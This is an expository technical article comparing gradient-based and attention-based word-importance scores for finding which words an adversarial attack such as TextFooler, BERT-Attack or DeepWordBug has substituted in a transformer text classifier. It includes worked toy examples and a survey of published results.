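# Gradient-based and attention-based word importance for locating adversarial substitutions in text classifiers

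## How attackers alter words, and what it means to find them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a review, spam or not spam for a message, or a topic for a news item. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to a text that makes the classifier give the wrong class although a human reader would still give the right one. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A sentiment classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

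One way to find the substituted word that caused a misclassification is to estimate how strongly each word influences the prediction and inspect the most influential words first. The estimate can come from the classifier's gradients, its attention weights, or both. How well this works depends partly on the estimate and partly on how the attacker chose the words.

### The victim classifier

The victim classifier, the model under attack, is usually a transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into subword tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads assign each token a set of weights over all the tokens in the text, and the layer uses these weights to mix information between tokens. At the end, the network produces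 one raw score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) attacks a BERT model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier does on a text $X$ if the right class is $y$:

$$\ell(X, y) = -\log p_y(X)$$

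Here $p_y(X)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. The loss is about 0.01 when this probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. Gradient-based word rankings use the same calculus to measure how fast the loss would change if a single word's embedding moved slightly. Computing the loss requires a label, and the attacker and defender supply different ones.

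### Replacing words with similar words

An attacker who swaps words for synonyms can turn a text of $W$ words, each with $T$ possible substitutes, into $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). For a 40-word news item with ten synonyms per word, that is more than $10^{41}$. These are too many to try, so most attackers rank the words by importance and work down the list.

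TextFooler, the method that Jin and colleagues introduced, is the standard semantic substitution attack, and *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) still uses it to test current transformers. The attacker sees nothing of the model's interior. All they can do is submit texts and read off the predicted class and its confidence. They begin by deleting each word $w_i$ of the original text in turn and recording how much confidence in the true class $y$ drops:

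$$I(w_i) = p_y(X) - p_y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted class, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new class. The attacker sorts the words by this score and leaves out stop words such as "the" and "when".

To replace the top word, TextFooler first collects up to 50 neighbours from word vectors designed for finding synonyms, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. It drops candidates with a different part of speech, then uses a separate sentence encoder to drop those that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much. It tries the remaining candidates on the victim classifier. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it substitutes the candidate that most reduces confidence in the true class, if any does, and moves on to the next word.

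Attackers leave an important word unchanged if it has no usable synonym, so someone reconstructing the attack could not identify the altered words even from the attacker's own ranking alone. In one of the film reviews that Jin and colleagues reproduce, the attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", but left "impossibly" and "estranged" unchanged, although they look just as negative.

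The attack is effective. On Yelp reviews it cut BERT's accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6%, on the AG's News topic dataset from 94.2% to 12.5%, and on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 13.9%, 22.0% and 6.1% of the words respectively, which at the average text lengths comes to roughly 21 words out of 152, 9 out of 43 and 13 out of 215. People mostly did not change their verdicts: on a set of short film reviews, human labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. (For that check the victim was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence.)

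*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan but takes its substitutes from a language model. It scores each word by replacing it with a mask token and measuring the fall in the logit of the correct class, then considers only a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring words. To find candidates, it runs the original text through a BERT model that has not been fine-tuned for the task and takes the $K$ most probable words at each position. The target word stays visible because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as fluent. A language model also predicts "good" and "bad" in much the same contexts, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters out antonyms with a synonym dictionary. As with TextFooler, the attack ends as soon as the label flips.

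Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces take more work to replace, because the attacker has to combine the predictions for each piece and rank the combinations by fluency. With $K = 48$ predictions per piece, a four-piece word has $48^4$ combinations, over five million. Tuck and Verma (2025) therefore used a version of BERT-Attack that swaps only whole words. Their experiments, reported in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, compare gradient and attention rankings from the defender's side.

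BERT-Attack tends to change fewer words than TextFooler. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Yelp, it altered 4.1% of the words, compared with 12.8% for TextFooler, and reduced the classifier's accuracy slightly further (to 5.1% versus 6.6%). At that rate, a defender would be looking for about six altered words in a 157-word review.

### Misspelling words

A character-level attack misspells words instead of replacing them with other words. The best-known example is DeepWordBug, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018). It also starts by ranking the words, using one of four scores. The simplest, Replace-1, measures how much the prediction changes when an "unknown" token replaces a word. The other three suit models that read in sequence. One compares the predictions just before and just after the model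 reads the word, another compares the predictions for the rest of the text with and without the word, and the last adds the two.

The attacker then makes one small edit to each top-ranked word by swapping two neighbouring letters, substituting a random letter, deleting a letter or inserting one. These edits turn "Computer" into "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" and "Comnputer" respectively. In the example sentence from Gao and colleagues, "my heart" becomes "my herat". People can easily read the misspelled words, but the word-level classifiers of 2018 could not recognize them, because they mapped any word missing from a fixed dictionary to a single "unknown" vector. Transformer tokenizers instead break a misspelled word into more pieces. On Yelp reviews, edits guided by Replace-1 lowered an LSTM classifier's accuracy from 95.9% to 37.8%, while the same kind of edits to randomly chosen words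 lowered it only to 95.4%.

The DeepWordBug attack published in 2018 differs from the version people now run. The published algorithm never checks whether the label has flipped. It edits words in ranked order until it reaches a limit on character edits, set at 30 in the main experiments, and may well keep altering words after the classifier has already failed. Most later work runs DeepWordBug through the TextAttack software library, whose search methods stop once the attack succeeds or the options run out. Tuck and Verma generated their DeepWordBug examples this way, so their altered texts contain no edits made after the flip.

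### How much the attacker's ranking matters

Attackers have tried nearly every kind of word ranking that defenders later borrowed. Yoo and colleagues compared several of them, changing only the order in which the attacker visits the words. The results below are for a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, with three sources of synonyms. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of queries to the classifier.

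| Ranking of the words | Word-vector synonyms | HowNet synonyms | WordNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with "unknown" token | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Delete | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Gradient | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |

Trying words in random order works surprisingly well. With WordNet synonyms it does as well as the deletion ranking, and with word-vector synonyms it trails by under four points. Yoo and colleagues got these results by letting the search run until it succeeded or had tried every word. Random choice did much worse when Jin and colleagues held the share of altered words at the level TextFooler needs. BERT's accuracy on AG's News after the attack was then 80.8%, compared with 12.5% when TextFooler's ranking was used. Presumably the random attacker succeeds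 in the unrestricted search by altering more words. If so, a ranking mainly helps an attacker alter fewer words, and an attacker who doesn't mind rewriting half the text has much less reason to target the most influential ones.

The gradient ranking in the table is fast because it scores every word with one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas deletion needs an extra forward pass for each word. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, used it in an attack called A2T. They take the gradient of the loss under the true label with respect to each word's embedding, add up the absolute values of its components, and average over subword tokens when a word has several. Using this ranking in TextFooler cut the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

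It is less clear whether gradients pick the right words. Gao and colleagues tried them as a baseline on Yelp, where character edits guided by gradients lowered their LSTM's accuracy only to 88.4%, compared with 37.8% for Replace-1. They concluded that the gradient is a bad measure of a word's importance. Gradients did better in the BERT results in the table, with a clear loss only for HowNet synonyms. Neither experiment tests whether gradients can find words that somebody has already altered, so defenders should treat the first result only as a warning.

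Attackers have also used attention. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, object to deletion scores because deleting a word also creates an odd new input, so it is unclear whether the missing word or the oddness of the input caused a drop in confidence. They take attention weights from a separate model, trained on a different dataset from the victim's, and multiply each word's weight by the largest change in the victim's confidence over a sample of substitutes for that word. This needed 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks and lowered the success rate by less than 2%.

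In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026) attacked two multilingual transformers that detect phishing text messages. They averaged the attention heads in each model's last layer and altered the three, six or ten tokens with the most attention. Untargeted changes had reduced the models' F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, by less than 3%. Changes to the high-attention tokens reduced it by up to 35%. However, the test set held only about 71 malicious messages, and the study did not compare these changes with an equal number at random tokens, so attention may not explain all of the larger drop.

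Newer attacks can also undo some of their substitutions. *SEP-Attack* (2026) replaces words in ranked order until the text is more than a set distance from the original, then restores the original words where the substitutions seem to matter least. The words still altered at the end have therefore been selected for influence twice, first by the ranking and then by the restoration step.

### What the defender sees

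The original text is $X$, its true label is $y$, and the text after the attack is $X'$. The flipped label $\hat{y}$ is the wrong class that the victim classifier assigns to $X'$. The altered words are at the positions where $X$ and $X'$ differ. The attacker ranked words using $X$ and $y$, but the defender receives only $X'$, runs the classifier on it to get $\hat{y}$, and must compute any importance score from those two.

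Tuck and Verma compute their gradient score from the loss with respect to the predicted class and keep only successful attacks, so the predicted class of every attacked text is the flipped label. The score therefore measures something different from the attacker's deletion test. The attacker deleted "Perfect" from the sentence about the actor to see how much it supported the label "positive", while the defender measures how "Spotless", a word the attacker never tested by deletion, affects the label "negative".

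There is still reason to expect the defender's scores to pick out altered words, because the attacker accepted each replacement for lowering confidence in the true class. With two classes, this also raises confidence in the wrong class, so altered words should carry some of the evidence for the wrong label, though untouched words may carry more. With four classes, as in AG's News, the link is weaker because a replacement can shift probability from the true class to a class other than the one finally predicted.

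Finding the altered words is also a separate task from detecting an attack. Tuck and Verma illustrate their method with "The film was severely terrible", which an attacker has made from "The film was severely awful". Detection means deciding whether the text is the product of an attack, and localisation means identifying "terrible" as the altered word. A detector could be correct without identifying the word. A ranking puts some word at the top of every text, even when an honest reviewer wrote the same sentence and no word was altered. Localisation therefore presupposes that an attack has been detected or assumed. It is still useful, because correcting a changed word requires its position. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of defences that identify the changed words and then correct them.

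The ranking methods require different levels of access to the model. To compute deletion and masking scores, one only has to submit texts and read the classifier's confidences, which is why outside attackers favour them. Attention scores require the attention weights from inside the network, which a single forward pass produces. Gradient scores require a backward pass, and therefore the model's parameters, and scores that combine attention with gradients need both. A company that trained its own spam filter can use any of these methods, but one that rents a classifier through a web interface is limited to deletion and masking scores unless it can find a substitute model. Tuck and Verma list the need for internal access as a limitation of their method and suggest taking gradients from a substitute, much as Maheshwary and colleagues took attention from a model that was not their target.

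## Ranking words by gradients

### The gradient norm

To score the words of a suspect text $X'$, the defender first computes the loss under the flipped label, $\ell = -\log p_{\hat{y}}(X')$. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to compute the gradient $\nabla_{e_j}\ell$ for the embedding $e_j$ of each subword token. This gradient is a vector of the same length as the embedding, and each component is the rate at which the loss changes as the matching component of the embedding changes.

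A ranking needs one number per word. Tuck and Verma take the L2 norm of each token's gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components, and add up the norms of the tokens $S_k$ that make up word $k$:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{j \in S_k} \left\| \nabla_{e_j} \ell \right\|_2$$

If a word's embedding $e_j$ moves by a small vector $\delta$, the loss changes by about $\nabla_{e_j}\ell \cdot \delta$. Among all steps of the same length, the one along the gradient changes the loss most, by about the step's length times the gradient's norm. The score therefore measures how much the loss would change, per unit of step length, if the embedding moved slightly in the most effective direction, whether or not any real word lies in that direction.

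Other ways of reducing the gradient vector to a single number can rank words differently. Yoo and Qi's attack uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute components. A gradient of (3, 4) has an L2 norm of 5 and an L1 norm of 7, while (5, 1) has norms of 5.1 and 6, so the L2 norm ranks the second token higher and the L1 norm ranks the first higher. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a defence that detects attacked texts and then tries to repair them, averages the components before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative components can then cancel, so (3, −3) averages to zero although its L2 norm is 4.2. Yoo and Qi also average over a word's tokens, whereas Tuck and Verma sum over them. This difference matters mostly for misspelled words, which split into more tokens.

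### A toy classifier

A classifier small enough to differentiate by hand shows what the norm picks up. Suppose it labels a review negative when a score $s$ is above zero. Each word $i$ has an embedding of two numbers: a value $u_i$, the evidence it supplies for "negative", and a key $q_i$, which sets its attention weight $a_i$ through a softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_k e^{q_k}}, \qquad s = \sum_i a_i u_i$$

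Raising a word's value by a small amount raises $s$ by $a_i$ times that amount. Raising its key gives the word more weight and takes weight from all the others, which helps only if the word's value is above the current average $s$. The two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u_i} = a_i, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial q_i} = a_i (u_i - s)$$

and the gradient norm of the word is $a_i\sqrt{1 + (u_i - s)^2}$. For a text of three words with $s = 0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, this gives:

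| Word | Attention weight $a$ | Value $u$ | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0 | 0.156 |
| film | 0.5 | 0 | 0.781 |
| terrible | 0.4 | 3 | 0.824 |

"Terrible" correctly ranks first, but only narrowly. "Film" supplies no evidence, yet its gradient norm is 0.781 because it holds half the attention, so changing its embedding would change the classifier's score a lot. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the score is to a word, and this can be high even when the word contributes nothing to the prediction. Deletion separates the two words much more clearly. Removing "terrible" lowers the classifier's score to 0, whereas removing "film" rescales the remaining attention weights to 0.2 and 0.8 and raises the score to 2.4.

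Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the exact gradient for a text classifier with one attention layer and several heads, and it has the same two parts as in the toy model. For each head, one part is the attention weight times the effect of the word's value on the output. The other is the attention weight times the gap between the word's value and the attention-weighted average value. Both parts contain the attention weight, so in such a model a word with almost no attention has almost no gradient, and gradient and attention rankings should overlap to some extent. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models. Their classifier has a single layer and no nonlinear steps besides the softmax, while the models attacked in practice have a dozen layers or more.

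### Which class the loss refers to

The toy calculation differentiated the score $s$. The defender instead differentiates the loss under the flipped label, while an attacker such as Yoo and Qi's differentiates it under the true label. With two classes, the choice of label does not affect the ranking.

To see why, let $z_c$ be the logit of class $c$, and let $t_c$ be 1 for the class in the loss and 0 for every other class. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c - t_c$, as Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, set out, so by the chain rule

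$$\nabla_{e_j} \ell = \sum_c (p_c - t_c)\, \nabla_{e_j} z_c$$

If the only classes are the flipped label $\hat{y}$ and the true label $y$, the two probabilities sum to one and the sum collapses. For the loss under the flipped label and under the true label respectively, it becomes

$$\nabla_{e_j} \ell_{\hat{y}} = -(1 - p_{\hat{y}})\, \nabla_{e_j}(z_{\hat{y}} - z_y), \qquad \nabla_{e_j} \ell_{y} = p_{\hat{y}}\, \nabla_{e_j}(z_{\hat{y}} - z_y)$$

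The gradient of the loss under either label is the gradient of the logit difference times a factor that is the same for every word in the text, so the choice of label doesn't change the order of the scores. In the toy classifier, $s$ is the logit difference, and $s = 1.2$ corresponds to a probability of 0.77 for "negative". The loss under "negative" gives norms of 0.036, 0.181 and 0.191, and the loss under "positive" gives 0.120, 0.600 and 0.633. "Terrible" has the largest norm under both labels, and the ratios between the norms are the same.

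The factor $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$ matters when comparing scores across texts. When the classifier is 99.9% sure of the flipped label, the factor is 0.001 and every word gets a tiny score. Lerma and Lucas consider these vanishing gradients a drawback of computing gradients after the softmax. They don't affect the ranking within one text, provided the computer stores the small numbers precisely enough, but a fixed threshold on raw scores would mostly pick out texts on which the classifier is unsure.

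The result also depends on taking the *difference* of the logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities and losses unchanged, because the softmax cancels it, but it can change the gradient of any single logit arbitrarily. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. A 2023 experiment in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* applied this change to an image classifier, which strongly distorted heatmaps computed from logits but did not affect those computed from probabilities. For a classifier that outputs one logit per class, a defender who backpropagates only the highest logit may therefore get a different ranking of words from one who backpropagates the loss.

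With three or more classes there is no common factor. The gradient of the loss for class $c$ is then

$$\nabla_{e_j} \ell_c = -\sum_{k \neq c} p_k\, \nabla_{e_j}(z_c - z_k)$$

which compares class $c$ with each rival and weights each comparison by the rival's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) contains the same decomposition for heatmaps of images. Changing the class changes both the comparisons and their weights, and the order of the words can change with them.

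Suppose a classifier gives a news item probabilities of 0.6 for Business, 0.3 for Science and 0.1 for World, and its embeddings are one-dimensional, so each gradient is a single number. For "tariff", the gradient is 2 for the Business and World logits and 0 for the Science logit. For "software", it is 2 for Business and Science and 0 for World. Under the predicted class, Business, "tariff" scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and "software" scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, because the gradient for "software" is the same for Business and for Science, the second most probable class. Under World, "tariff" still scores 0.6 but "software" scores 1.8, so "software" now ranks first.

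On AG's News, then, a defender using the flipped label mostly finds words that separate that label from the runner-up. An attack that stops at the first flip will often leave the true class as the runner-up, so the score would be close to one that compares only those two classes. When a third class is the runner-up, the ranking partly reflects the difference between the flipped label and that class, which the attacker wasn't trying to change.

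### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

A norm is never negative, so it cannot tell a word that supports the predicted class from one that opposes it. Gradient times input restores the sign. For an output $F$, such as the score or the probability of the predicted class, the score of a token is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient:

$$\text{GI}_j = e_j \cdot \nabla_{e_j} F$$

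In a linear model, gradient times input is the product of coefficient and feature value, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat it as the natural starting point for deep networks too. It estimates how much $F$ would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming that $F$ changes linearly along the way, so it approximates the deletion test that attackers run while using little compute. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, all the methods they compared gave "questionable" a large weight in a sentiment prediction, but gradient times input was the only gradient method that marked the word's contribution as negative.

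The sign of a word's score looks useful for locating substitutions, because with two classes the attacker chose each substitute to push the prediction towards the flipped label. A word that pushes the prediction away from that label is unlikely to be a substitute, however sensitive the classifier is to it.

Gradient scores can mislead when the straight-line assumption fails. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 raised the output to 1. This problem, called saturation, can change the ranking when it occurs inside the network, because it can lower one word's score without lowering its neighbours'. The factor $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$ doesn't change the ranking because it shrinks every word's score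 equally.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the flat spot by measuring the gradient along a whole path instead of at its end. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $b$, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual embeddings $e$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (e_j - b_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_j} F\big(b + t(e - b)\big)\, dt$$

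For text, the usual baseline is an all-zero embedding for every token. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, equal to the change in output. For any text, the token scores likewise add up to the change in output, $F(e) - F(b)$, a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the path. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per text instead of one.

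In TextShield, Shen and colleagues instead move only one word's embedding from zero to its actual value and keep the other words fixed. Summed over the embedding's components, the integral equals the difference between the output for the full text and the output with that embedding set to zero. This is the attacker's deletion test with a zero vector in place of the missing word, so one extra forward pass per word would give the same number.

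The three measures have the following values when applied to $s$ in the toy classifier, where keys of 0, 1.61 and 1.39 produce the attention weights above.

| Word | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.156 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.781 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| terrible | 0.824 | 2.20 | 1.62 |

"Terrible" and "film" have very different scores on both signed measures. "Film" now counts against the negative label because it draws attention away from "terrible", the only negative word. The integrated gradients add up to 1.2, the value of $s$.

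Gradient times input and integrated gradients give signed scores, but both depend on the zero vector meaning "no word here", which the toy classifier does not guarantee. Lowering every key by 3 leaves the attention weights, the output and the gradient norms unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between keys. But gradient times input then gives 0.36 for "the", 0.83 for "film" and 0.04 for "terrible", so it ranks "terrible", the only word that matters, last. Integrated gradients give 0.28, 0.37 and 0.56, which still ranks "terrible" first, though by a smaller margin.

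Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, claiming that it is the only one of its family that always gives equal credit to inputs with equal roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and provides four new sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method. The dispute hardly matters for localisation, because the axioms define a fair division of the output among the words, which can still give most of the credit to words that the attacker didn't change.

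### Do attacks change high-gradient words most?

Shen and colleagues offer a direct argument that they do. They picture an attacker who follows the gradient. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss that is low when the classifier gives the wrong class the attacker wants. The attacker lowers it by moving each word's embedding a small step of rate $r$ against the gradient, and the chain rule splits that step in two:

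$$w_i' = w_i - r\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = w_i - r\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial F_y}\,\frac{\partial F_y}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $F_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the class it originally predicted. The factor $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial F_y$ is the same for every word, so the size of a word's step is proportional to the size of its gradient, $\partial F_y / \partial w_i$. Shen and colleagues infer from this that large gradients should help reveal an attack.

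The algebra is correct for the attacker it describes, but TextFooler and BERT-Attack work differently. They make large changes to a few words and leave the rest unchanged. The available substitutes determine how far a word moves, regardless of the size of its gradient.

The derivation also uses gradients computed on the original text, but a defender can compute them only on the altered text, where the substitute may have a quite different gradient. The saturating function above is an extreme case. Its gradient is 1 at $x = 0$, so an attacker following the gradient moves $x$ and might land at 2, where the gradient is 0. The defender would then give the lowest rank to the input that moved most. This may not be typical, but the derivation does not rule it out. Apart from this problem, the derivation supports ranking words by the length of the gradient vector, which determines the length of the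 step, rather than by the average of its components, which TextShield uses.

There is some indirect evidence that gradients on the altered text are useful all the same. When TextShield's detector flags a text, a second component, the corrector, computes gradient scores on that text and marks as suspect every word whose score exceeds

$$R_{\min} + \beta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the text. It then swaps each suspect for its most frequent synonym and classifies the result. A $\beta$ of 0.4 worked best. Shen and colleagues compared this with choosing the words in other ways. Replacing rare words instead cost between 7.3 and 10.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the attack, and replacing all nouns and verbs cost between 5.8 and 7.0.

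So the scores do carry information about which words to replace. But the experiment counts restored labels, not altered words found, and these counts can differ. For the toy classifier's gradient norms, the threshold at $\beta = 0.4$ would be 0.42, and both "film" and "terrible" would be suspects. Rewriting an influential word that the attacker left alone may also push the prediction back to the true class, which the experiment would count as a success. Testing localisation requires comparing the ranking with the attacker's edits.

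### How stable the rankings are

A gradient ranking can change a lot while the prediction stays the same. Suppose "movie" replaces "film" in the toy classifier, with the same value of 0 but a slightly higher key, 2.01 instead of 1.61. The attention weights become 0.08, 0.60 and 0.32, and $s$ falls from 1.2 to 0.96, so the review is still classified as negative. But the gradient norm of "terrible" drops to 0.73, while that of "movie" is 0.83, so a neutral word now ranks first.

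Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, searched for such substitutions deliberately. They took 500 correctly classified texts and replaced words with near-synonyms, keeping the predicted label and choosing the replacement that most changed the explanation. Then they compared the word rankings before and after with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For a BERT classifier with one word replaced, the results were:

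| Ranking method | SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Deleting each word | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Yang and colleagues use "vanilla gradient" for what is actually gradient times input, since their formula multiplies the gradient by the embedding. On SST-2, the top five words before and after the substitution shared fewer than three words on average for gradient times input, and about three and a half for integrated gradients. These results are close to the worst case because the search chose substitutions to disrupt the rankings. When Yang and colleagues picked the position at random and optimized only the substitute, the SST-2 correlations rose to 0.62 for gradient times input and 0.80 for integrated gradients.

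The effect can be more drastic in single examples. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". The classifier still labelled the text negative, with 95% confidence instead of 99%, but the correlation between the old and new importance scores was −0.05. Their attack disturbed gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights across classifiers that included BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, so switching from gradients to attention does not avoid the problem.

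An ordinary attacker wants only to flip the label, so these correlations do not measure how often a defender's ranking is wrong. They do show that a more careful attacker could influence the ranking. If several synonyms would flip the label, an attacker who knew or could approximate the victim model's gradients could choose the one with the lowest gradient score. Neither experiment tested flipping the label and manipulating the ranking together, because both required the predicted class to stay the same.

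Altering the classifier, as well as the text, can distort a gradient ranking. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small second network, called a facade model, to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes while having large gradients at chosen words. They then merged it with a BERT sentiment classifier by adding the two models' outputs. Adding the same amount to every logit would not have changed the loss gradient, so the facade's logits must differ slightly from one another, and those small differences must change sharply with the input.

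The merged classifier agreed with the original on 99% of predictions, and accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.2%. Words were ranked by the absolute value of gradient times input. The share of texts in which a stop word ranked first rose from 13.9% to 97.2%. A second facade, aimed at the first token of the text, raised the share of texts in which that token ranked first from 8.3% to 99.5%.

Integrated gradients were much more robust, presumably because a function whose value hardly changes along the path adds little to the integral. Stop words ranked first in 10.0% of texts both before and after the merger. The figure rose to 46.7% when Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients.

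This attack requires altering the victim classifier itself, which a word-substitution attacker usually cannot do. A defender who trained the classifier can largely ignore it. A defender who downloaded a trained model, or who takes gradients from a substitute supplied by someone else, has more reason to be careful. Wang and colleagues recommend checking gradient rankings against methods that use only the classifier's outputs, which misleading gradients do not affect.

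## Ranking words by attention

Attention scores avoid the choice of which output to differentiate, because they reuse weights that the classifier computes on the way to its prediction.

### From attention weights to word scores

Each attention head turns every token's vector into three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query $g_i$ matches the key $k_j$:

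$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(g_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(g_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights from token $i$ to all tokens, including itself, sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, and the result feeds into token $i$'s vector in the next layer. The toy classifier in the previous section has one fixed query, so a single number per word could serve as the key.

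Each attention head produces a square matrix. Row $i$ holds the attention that token $i$ gives, and column $j$ holds the attention that token $j$ receives. A BERT model with 12 layers and 12 heads produces 144 matrices for every text, so ranking the words requires reducing these matrices to one number per word.

The simplest scores use only the last layer. BERT places a classification token in front of the text and predicts the class from that token's final vector, as Mihaila (2026) explains in *Learning to Explain*. A natural score for a word is therefore the attention it receives from the classification token, whose attention to all the words forms one row of the matrix. Another option is to average all the rows, which gives the attention the word receives from the whole text. In both cases the defender adds up the scores of a word's subword tokens.

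The defender also has to combine the attention weights from different heads, usually by taking their mean or maximum. Lopardo and colleagues point out that heads often concentrate on different parts of a text, so these two methods can rank words very differently. Suppose one head gives "terrible" a weight of 0.6 and "film" 0.35, and another gives them 0 and 0.35. The mean ranks "film" first, with 0.35 against 0.30, while the maximum ranks "terrible" first, with 0.60 against 0.35.

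### What the weights leave out

In the toy classifier, "the", "film" and "terrible" have attention weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Ranking by attention puts "film" first, although it supplies no evidence for either class. A word's contribution to the output is its attention weight multiplied by its value. The contributions here are 0, 0 and 1.2, so the whole score comes from "terrible".

This can hide a substitution completely. Suppose an attacker replaces "terrible" with "ghastly", which in this classifier has the same key but a value of −1. The score falls from 1.2 to −0.4 and the label flips to positive. The attention weights are still 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the ranking does not change. The gradient norm also ranks "film" first, with 0.54 against 0.47 for "ghastly". Only the signed score, gradient times input, identifies "ghastly" as the word that pushes the prediction towards "positive".

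Lopardo and colleagues' exact analysis of a one-layer classifier also shows, more generally, that attention weights omit both the value vectors and the final linear layer. If that layer maps a word's value vector to zero, the word has no direct effect on the output, however much attention it receives. Attention weights, like gradient norms, also have no sign. In Lopardo and colleagues' sentiment example, the mean and the maximum attention over heads both ranked "popular" as the most important word, while every other method disagreed.

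They also derived what LIME computes for the same classifier. LIME replaces random sets of words with an "unknown" token and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts, LIME takes account of what a word contributes, because the word's coefficient is roughly proportional to its attention weight times its value vector's effect on the output, minus the same product for the "unknown" token in its place.

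Attention in a deep transformer is more sensitive to substitutions than attention in the toy classifier. A new value vector in the first layer changes the vectors from which later layers compute their queries and keys, so attention in those layers can respond to the altered word. However, it is harder to tell which word a later layer is attending to.

### Attention rollout

By the last layer, the vector at the position of "film" contains information from many other words, so attention to that position is not the same as attention to the word "film". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout to trace the attention weights back to the input.

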